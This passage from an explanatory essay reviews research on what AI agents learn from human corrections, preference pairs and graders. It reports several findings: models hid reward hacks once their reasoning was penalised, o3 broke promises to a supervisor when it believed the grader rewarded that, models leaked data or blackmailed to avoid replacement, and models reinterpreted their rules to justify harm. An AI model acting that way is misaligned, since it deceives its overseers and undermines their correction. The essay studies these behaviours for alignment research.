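| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
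| DPO: prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO: prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO: prefer one response with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

No response in the third row's training data had more than three sections, yet the trained model made almost every word a heading. It had learned that more sections are better, and no pair showed how many were too many. Someone who accepts three sections and rejects two probably wants about three. In the same way, an overseer who prefers one confirmation question to none might get an agent that asks a dozen.

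The experiment tested the *delta learning hypothesis*, which holds that a model can improve from the difference between two outputs even when both are worse than what it can already produce. Geng and colleagues also tested this on general ability, using responses from models weaker than the one they were training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an average benchmark score of 63.9, which fell to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the better response in each pair but rose to 64.5 when it was trained with DPO to prefer the better response to the worse one.

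Geng and colleagues then used the idea to simplify the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o judgments. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a model half its size and always marked the larger model's response as chosen, so they needed no judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks.

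This is encouraging for training on corrections, because even an overseer's hurried fix can teach the agent something if it is better than the output it replaced. But the result is weak evidence about whether the model learns the overseer's reason, because benchmark scores can rise from any useful difference between the outputs, including one that the person choosing between them never noticed.

### When both answers are wrong

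In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from the difference that the labels are meant to capture. In math, developers usually mark a solution with the right final answer as chosen and one with a wrong answer as rejected. Lee and colleagues had Nemotron-4B solve 3,500 problems and paired its solutions in four ways: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They used DPO to train a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set of pairs.

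The larger model scored about 71.1% on math before training. Training on any of the four sets raised its score to between 71.9% and 73.0%, with right over wrong helping most and wrong over wrong least. Because preferring right answers to wrong ones and preferring wrong answers to right ones both helped, the correctness of the final answer can't explain both gains.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. In another experiment, a language model rated solutions on several criteria, including whether each step followed from the previous one. Training on the 5,000 pairs of solutions with the largest gaps in rated quality worked as well as, or better than, training on all 16,500.

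Another possible explanation for the wrong-over-right result is that some of the gain comes from practice with math solutions, whichever one the label favors. By contrast, Geng and colleagues found that training a model to prefer its own responses to a weaker model's raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the score to 63.2. All these effects are small, and the two teams used different models and tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that a model has learned "prefer correct answers" just because its math improved after training on correct answers.

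In tests on science and engineering questions, models trained on the sets with wrong answers on the rejected side scored slightly higher, at 57.1% to 57.3% compared with 56.6% to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions. If so, an agent could learn more from the rejected output than from its replacement, but the difference in these tests was less than one percentage point.

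### The habits of two writers

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that differs between them will help predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out by how much. Suppose a feature appears in a share *a* of the first model's responses and a share *b* of the second's. A classifier that looks only at this feature will identify the chosen response with accuracy

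½ + ½ × |a − b|

For example, say the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%. In 56% of pairs only the chosen response has bullets, and in 6% only the rejected one does. In the other 38%, the classifier has to guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 56% + 19% = 75%, even if bullet points have nothing to do with quality.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. A difference in the two models' habits can also mislead training even if it averages out across subjects. For example, if one model uses more headings than the other in math and fewer in code, a model in training can still use headings as a shortcut within each subject.

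Curci and colleagues found large differences of this kind. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. The figure was 87% for two Gemma models and 55% for a dataset with many generators and a language model as judge. Two OLMo models wrote responses of similar length but formatted them differently. On math problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. A rate of 50% would mean that formatting was uninformative.

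The researchers then trained small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on both kinds of data. OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks rose 4.8 points with the many-generator dataset and fell 0.1 with the two-generator sets. The models trained on the two-generator sets were much more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses, but they did not get better at the tasks.

The two datasets also differed in how the better response was chosen, since only the larger one used a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore built a third kind of dataset with nine generators and no judge, in which the chosen response came from a model with better benchmark results. It beat the two-generator average for three of the four models they trained, but still did much worse than the judged data. So having more generators helps, though it seems to explain only part of the gap. The researchers did not test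 individual habits directly by removing them, because the relevant habits vary by subject and nobody can list them all beforehand.

These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched a strong model's performance using only two generators. The outcome may depend on how large the real difference in quality is compared with the difference in habits, and on which model learns from the pairs.

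Corrections from a single overseer have the same structure, because the agent writes every rejected output and the overseer writes every replacement. If the agent comments 90% of its scripts and the overseer comments 20%, a lack of comments alone will predict the overseer's choice 85% of the time. A model trained on these pairs could stop writing comments even though no one objected to them. The 85% figure assumes that the overseer rewrites each script from scratch, independently of the agent's version. A light edit, such as adding one backup line, keeps the agent's comments and formatting, so the model learns little or nothing about those features from it.

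### Right verdict, wrong reason

Some newer reward models write a short critique of the two outputs before choosing one, so researchers can compare the model's stated reasons with a person's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using a dataset in which people had explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right output but wrote a flawed critique in 26.1% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6%, and a smaller specialized reward model in 44.2%. In one of their examples, two messages comfort a friend who has lost a job. A person objects that the second minimizes the friend's pain, while the model's critique calls the first "overly somber".

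The same models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on math problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A guess is unlikely to solve a hard equation, but a guess about which of two outputs is better will be right half the time. Suppose a judge identifies the real reason in 60% of pairs and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and if it is rewarded for every correct verdict, a quarter of those rewards will be for lucky guesses.

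These percentages treat the human critique as the standard, but a sound critique can mention something the person left out. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how closely the critiques matched, and versions of that method agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80% to 94% of 49 test examples. The tested models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the agreement in more detail in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split each human explanation into separate points and used the term *rationale consistency* for the average share of those points that a model also made. In one example, a user wants advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert prefers the second set of ads, partly because the first never names the product and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose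 the second set too, but o3 matches three of the expert's four points and o3-mini matches none. The reasons o3-mini gives are that the second set uses emojis and includes a statement that it is under 100 characters, which o3-mini does not check.

Across the whole dataset, o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, so a developer who looked only at their verdicts would have missed that o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human points.

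When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with rewards only for choosing the same output as the human expert, the reasons it gave got worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on data like its training data and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Checking details takes more work than noticing that an answer looks thorough, and both earn the same reward when they lead to the same choice. Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict reversed the decline.

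A model's written critique may not reflect the real reason for its verdict, so these studies don't show directly which features the model used. But poor critiques are at least a warning that the verdict may depend on something the human would not endorse, especially if the model judges outputs unlike those in its training data.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often a program or another model. Sometimes the model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code only to pass the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

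What a model learns from a low score, which is a kind of rejection, depends on what the score penalizes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results. Mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

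Suppose there are 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, there are 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Hacks with some mention would then have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The 61% drop is in how often hacking-related words appear, so it can be much larger than the drop in hacks the model mentions at all.

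In the penalized attempts, the model took a shortcut and wrote about doing so. It could avoid the penalty by dropping either the shortcut or the mention of it, but dropping the shortcut would also give up the points it earns. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it subtracts 2, and an honest attempt at a very hard task usually earns 0. A shortcut the model mentions then scores −1, and one it doesn't mention scores 1. Training will make unmentioned shortcuts more common, even if the model never reasons about how to avoid the penalty.

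In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, though the runs were small. An overseer could cause the same problem by rejecting every plan that mentions overwriting a file while approving scripts without reading them. The agent would stop mentioning overwrites in its plans, but its scripts might still contain them.

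### A rule that no rejection can eliminate

Suppose a grader rejects commands that destroy shared files. A model could learn "don't destroy shared files" or "don't do what the grader rejects". As long as the grader makes no mistakes, both rules lead to the same behavior and earn the same scores.

The second rule, "please the grader", fits every rejection the grader issues, including the mistaken ones, because it is defined by those rejections. If the grader judges 1,000 commands and gets 50 wrong, the intended rule matches 950 verdicts and "please the grader" matches all 1,000. A misclick could make candidate elimination discard the intended rule, but no verdict could make it discard "please the grader". More varied tasks help rule out accidental features such as comments, since the grader will eventually accept an output without them, but they don't help rule out "please the grader", because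 the same grader judges every task.

A model can use such a rule only if it can represent the grader and predict its verdicts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

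To measure this, they changed what the model believed and watched whether its behavior followed:

1. They made two copies of the same saved version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the opposite.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

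The late version of o3 broke the promise more often when it believed that leadership preferred honesty, whereas a model that simply followed its developers' wishes should have broken it less often.

| Saved version | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

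The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the change in its behavior came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs in training documents because a model might not believe a strange claim in its prompt, or might recognize the claim as a test and try to please the testers. They also used 14 coding evaluations in which the grader or the users had harmless preferences, such as a liking for double quotation marks. Averaged over these evaluations, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its behavior changed comparatively little.

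The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the honesty test compared only two saved versions of one model. Safety training might also have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more reinforcement learning, since predicting the grader works in nearly every training task, while most other shortcuts work in only a few. They also found that the average shift in behavior toward the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training that taught it to reward-hack.

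Learning to please the overseer can be harmful even when an agent learns from one person and is meant to do what that person wants, because the overseer can only reject what they notice. The agent could hide an overwrite in a long script, as could an agent that treats rejections as penalties. If the overseer later found the overwrite and rejected the script, that rejection would fit the rule of pleasing the overseer as well as the earlier ones did.

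## What changes when training supplies the reason

Preference pairs leave out the reason for a choice, but developers can add it to the training data, either in documents used for training before any examples or in the examples themselves. Several teams tested this in 2026, but none trained on live human rejections. They used examples and documents written mostly by language models. They also knew the intended reason from the start, whereas an agent learning from an overseer would have to infer it first.

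### Two reasons for the same preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or because of how the cheeses taste. The conversations fit all three explanations.

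A *model spec* is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two, which gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One based them on a liking for affordable and accessible things, and the other on a liking for things associated with American culture. The researchers then trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B in two stages:

1. *Midtraining.* Each copy, which had so far only learned to predict text, trained on many synthetic documents discussing one of the two specs.
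2. *Fine-tuning.* Both copies trained on the same conversations about cheese.

Afterwards, the researchers asked about subjects unrelated to cheese. The first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Both copies trained on the same cheese conversations, so those conversations can't explain the difference between the copies. Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the whole effect.

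Still, the two stages might simply add up. Documents about America could make a model somewhat more pro-American, and the cheese conversations could add a little more, without the model ever treating one as the reason for the other. To check this, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with six models and calculated

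interaction = (score with both − score with cheese only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

For example, if the documents raise a model's pro-American score by 20 points without the cheese conversations and by 30 points with them, the interaction is 10 points. A positive interaction means the two stages together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, for instance, showed the interaction for American values but not for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues had to recreate some of the original materials. The effect seems real, but it depends on the model and the value.

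Supplying reasons also carries a risk. In the experiment, the same examples taught either value depending on the documents, so a wrong reason could be taught as effectively as the right one. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that the overseer rejected the settings change only because the folder was shared, and a developer writes training documents based on that conclusion. Examples that should have taught the model to make backups could then teach it to stay out of shared folders.

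### Harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tested their method on *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model manages email for a company and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler, each with one user message and one reply.

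The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
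| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The second row is the comparison method, based on one stage of an existing technique called deliberative alignment. Its examples already include reasoning about the spec, so the documents helped even a model already trained on some reasons. Training on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning also beat the comparison method on both models. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got 48% and 14% for the comparison method and 3% and 11% for the full method, close to the original results.

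The advantage can disappear with enough ordinary training. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). With Qwen2.5, a model trained on the documents needed about one-fortieth as many examples to do equally well. With Qwen3, it needed about one-tenth as many when the examples included written reasoning, but the model without the documents caught up when given enough of them. Both then took almost no harmful actions, so a harder test might still find a difference. These comparisons also don't count the training on the documents.

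### Explanations or more rules

A developer who can lengthen a spec could explain its rules or add more of them. For a coding agent, an explanation might be that overwriting a shared file can destroy work nobody can recreate. Extra rules might cover deleting, moving and truncating files separately. The explanation could help the agent in a case no rule covers, but the extra rules leave less to interpretation.

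Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules. The last two were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three. Training on either of the last two specs led to fewer harmful actions than training on the rules alone.

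The researchers also measured *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations did better than subrules, though on Qwen3 there was little misuse left to prevent. They covered both what the rules were for and why a model should follow them. Either part could have produced the improvement, but only knowing what a rule is for would help an agent work out what it covers.

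### When a few examples favor another reason

Baines and colleagues also invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, with GLM-4.5-Air as the model, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

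The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the first version's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit, about as much as before.

A learner that treats its examples as correct should make this switch, because "choose the cheapest crew" fits all of the first version's new examples and "follow the charter" fits only 98% of them. Candidate elimination would discard the charter after one conflicting example, just as it discarded the overseer's true rule after a misclick. In corrections, a small but consistent error is therefore dangerous. If a hurried overseer approves a few risky commands because they are fast, a model might learn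 to favor speed over a reason that its developer had explained at length.

The documents in the email test gave more protection. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the examples contradict the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. When 20% of the examples were contradictory, the rate for the model trained with the documents was back at 67%, about where it had started.

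Explaining a rule was also less effective than demonstrating it. The charter had seven clauses that could decide a case, and in one experiment the examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when it had been trained on documents about them and 19% when it hadn't. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions. A developer who writes down an overseer's principle should therefore probably include some cases showing how it applies.

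Another negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI behaves well, and another copy on scenarios in which it behaves badly. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two copies' average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly. The documents included the fictional AI's reasons but weren't about the model's own spec, and the researchers didn't follow them with training on examples of good behavior. The result is therefore more a warning about using documents alone than a failed replication of Li and colleagues' experiment.

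### Examples that contain reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put reasons into the example responses as well. Their starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved harmfully in 22% of cases across three tests that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers generated more scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model hadn't taken the harmful option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests.

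They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. The best set of instructions was to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the resulting responses. These discussed ethics and values more often than the earlier responses, which might simply ignore the harmful option. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain it.

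A third dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but does not have to act. Three million tokens of this data reduced harmful behavior as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, which suggests that it had learned more than how to handle the three tests.

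The reasons may not explain the difference, because the quality of the responses changed too. Instructions to be open and defer to people could improve what the model does as well as how it explains itself. In one of the improved responses, the model plans to document an unfair situation openly and raise it through proper channels. A model could learn from that plan even if the response gave no reason for it.

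The advice dataset has the same problem. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the trained model behaved harmfully 19% of the time, compared with about 1% for the full process. The unrevised responses were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so discussing ethics alone does not explain the lower rate. But the rewriting may have improved the advice itself, the reasons for it, or both.

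Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping each response's recommendation and either removing only the reason or replacing it with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the rate of harmful behavior stayed near 1%, the reasons were probably not responsible for the improvement. For now, the safest conclusion is that models learn much more from good responses with reasons than from responses chosen only because they avoid a bad action. A developer who uses an overseer's rejections only to filter out bad examples is probably missing some of what a model could learn from those rejections.

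Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about AIs behaving well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction. Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found gains outside the subjects they had trained on.

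### When rewards contradict the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking the rules it has learned. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on one of three constitutions. All three contained the same five rules, including "avoid harm" and "never game an evaluation", but they gave different reasons for following them:

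- *Bare rules* came without a reason.
- *Assigned rules* applied because the constitution assigned them to the model.
- *Value-grounded rules* followed from support for America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

The models learned these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with value-grounded rules cited benefits to America.

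The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only those rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that form, up from 8%. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. The three kinds of reason made little difference. A model trained without the rule against harm was about as slow to learn the behavior, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

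Rewards for cheating on coding tasks had a similar effect. Models with assigned rules and models with value-grounded rules both learned to cheat, and any difference between them was within the variation between repeated runs. Both kept some of their earlier training, since on simpler written tasks unlike the coding tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training to cheat.

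The constitutions had a clearer effect on how the models reasoned. When the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to the math requests, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Among the models trained on a constitution, the one with value-grounded rules argued this way about as often as the other two.

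Li and colleagues had found that explanations made this kind of argument rarer, but they tested models that had not been rewarded for breaking the rules, which may explain the different results. A model can earn the reward and still appear to follow "avoid harm" if it narrows what it counts as harm. Similarly, a coding agent that gets approval mainly for speed might keep the principle "don't destroy colleagues' work" but stop counting settings files as work.

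Khursheed and colleagues used only one small model, trained it once on each constitution, and used deliberately artificial rewards. Their value-grounded reason was also only loosely related to the rule. Concern for America's reputation gives a model little basis for judging whether a borderline request is harmful. An explanation of the harm itself might work better, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

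### Reasons and firm rules in published specs

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on explained values than on strict rules. Askell and colleagues write that they want Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. They also worry about what a model might infer from an unexplained rule. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. Either motive would fit most of the training examples, but self-protection would better explain the cases where the advice doesn't help.

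OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version groups its guidance under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care over those affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed style guidance. It also adds a subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. The firm safety boundaries and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users remain.

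A model trained on explained values still needs good examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If every relevant principle supports the same answer, the example can't show which should take priority in a conflict. A complete rewrite of a rejected command has the same weakness. Two similar cases with different answers would teach the model more.

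There is also a good case for keeping some rules firm. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make a model more predictable and its violations easier to spot. Such rules also don't depend on the model's good sense, and they make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly. The constitution favors them where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Anthropic uses a few absolute rules, called hard constraints, for especially high-stakes behavior. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

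That last request addresses the risk that a model can reason its way out of a rule, as the models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment did. But those models did so as readily with bare rules as with explained ones, so leaving out the explanation doesn't prevent it. A coding agent's developer could explain why backups matter and also have the file system block any overwrite of a shared file that has no backup. The block would work however the agent interpreted the rule, and the explanation would help the agent in cases the block doesn't cover.

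## How much a few corrections can settle

The training experiments used thousands of examples, but an overseer may correct an agent only a few times in a project. How much the agent can learn from those corrections depends largely on who chooses the cases.

### Asking and being taught

In the settings example, 16 candidate reasons fit the first rejection. If the agent can ask about any action it likes, it needs four questions:

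- Would the same overwrite be fine with a backup?
- Would it be fine in a private folder?
- Would it be fine after colleagues agreed?
- Would it be fine to delete the file instead of overwriting it?

Each question describes a near miss, so the answer halves the list of candidate reasons. Three questions wouldn't always be enough, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight candidates. With 30 features, the agent needs 30 questions unless it can assume that the reason is a single feature. In that case, five questions are enough, because each one can test half of the remaining features at once.

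A teacher who knows the reason can be much quicker. If the reason is simply "no backup", two examples are enough, however many features the agent tracks. The teacher first rejects an action with only that feature, such as deleting a private file with no backup after asking its owner. Only two candidates, "no backup" and the one that forbids everything, would forbid this action. The teacher then accepts an action with none of the features, which rules out the second candidate.

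Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a measure. For each rule in a set, they find the shortest list of labeled examples that eliminates every other rule. The *teaching dimension* is the length of the longest of these lists. When a rule requires *r* out of *n* features to be present together, its shortest list has *r* + 1 examples, or *n* if the rule uses every feature.

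| Features in the reason | Teacher's examples, 4 features | Teacher's examples, 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Questions the agent would need | 4 | 30 |

The teacher first rejects an action that has exactly the features in the reason, which shows that no other feature is necessary. Then, for each of those features, the teacher accepts a near miss, an action that lacks only that feature.

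An agent that trusted its teacher to leave out everything irrelevant could learn the reason from just the first example. Goldman and Kearns exclude such agreements between teacher and learner, because the two could then also agree on a secret code. Their lists of examples work for any learner that keeps only the rules consistent with those examples.

Some rules take many examples to teach, even for a perfect teacher. Suppose the overseer either has no objections or objects to one of the 16 possible actions. If there is an objection, the overseer can teach it with one rejection. If there are none, the overseer has to accept all 16 actions to show this, because each acceptance rules out only one possible objection. Similarly, an overseer can quickly teach an isolated exception to a rule but can't easily show that a rule has no exceptions.

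### Why corrections teach less

Overseers can choose a replacement, but they can only reject what the agent proposes. Suppose an overseer rejects a change to a file in a shared folder only because the file has no backup. No replacement can show that the shared folder was irrelevant, because "no backup" and "no backup in a shared folder" both allow any change to a file with a backup. To tell the two reasons apart, the overseer has to reject a change to a private file with no backup. A teacher choosing the examples would start with that case, but a careful agent won't propose it.

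The agent therefore learns least about how broadly a reason applies. It can ask, or the overseer can say "I want backups of private files too", which gives the agent the information it would have got from the missing rejection.

### What silence shows

Most of what an agent does gets no response at all. Suppose the overseer reviews a random 10% of actions and rejects every bad one they see. The agent has done the same kind of thing ten times without hearing anything, and at the start it gave a 50% chance that the overseer would object. If the action is bad, the chance of ten silences is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the action is fine, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule,

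P(bad, given ten silences) = (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

The agent would need 28 silent repetitions to get below 5%.

Real reviewers also miss things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. In each session, the researchers altered one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests with automated checks. But if an overseer reviews 10% of actions and catches 13.6% of the bad ones among them, ten actions without a correction lower the probability that this kind of action is bad only from 50%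 to 47%.

The calculation also assumes that each review is a new chance to notice the problem. If the approval screen never shows whether there is a backup, ten reviews without an objection provide no more evidence than one.

Explicit approvals also vary in their value as evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans they see. Most single actions are probably routine, and Anthropic suspects that many people approve them without reading. An approved plan is therefore probably better evidence than an approved action.

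Silence can even mean disapproval. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, model a trainer who misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer says nothing about an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and nothing about one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. Then

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

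P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The 10% example is the case where ε = 0, μ⁺ = 1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The table uses ε = 0.1 and starts from a 50% chance that the action was wrong. The last column comes from Loftin, Peng and colleagues' longer account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), which sorted real training sessions by the trainer's habits. In three other sessions, the trainer rarely responded to anything.

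| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance the action was wrong, after silence | Sessions of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds either way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 93 |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 82% | 125 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 6 |

In one study, trainers taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. One algorithm treated their feedback as evidence about the right move, but assumed that they usually responded whether the dog's move was right or wrong. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. Another algorithm also inferred what each trainer's silence meant, from situations where explicit feedback had already shown the right move. In a later study with dog trainers, who often gave only rewards, this algorithm learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with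 23% for the first algorithm.

People who oversee coding agents probably object more often than they praise, so their silence should usually be weak evidence of approval. Their habits may change with experience. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. An agent could estimate what a particular overseer's silence means from cases where it later learned what the overseer thought, such as when the overseer deleted code without comment.

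### Acting before the reason is clear

The most cautious policy is to take only actions that every remaining candidate allows. But an agent that follows this policy gives up useful work and, like the agent that makes backups indefinitely, never finds out whether its caution was necessary.

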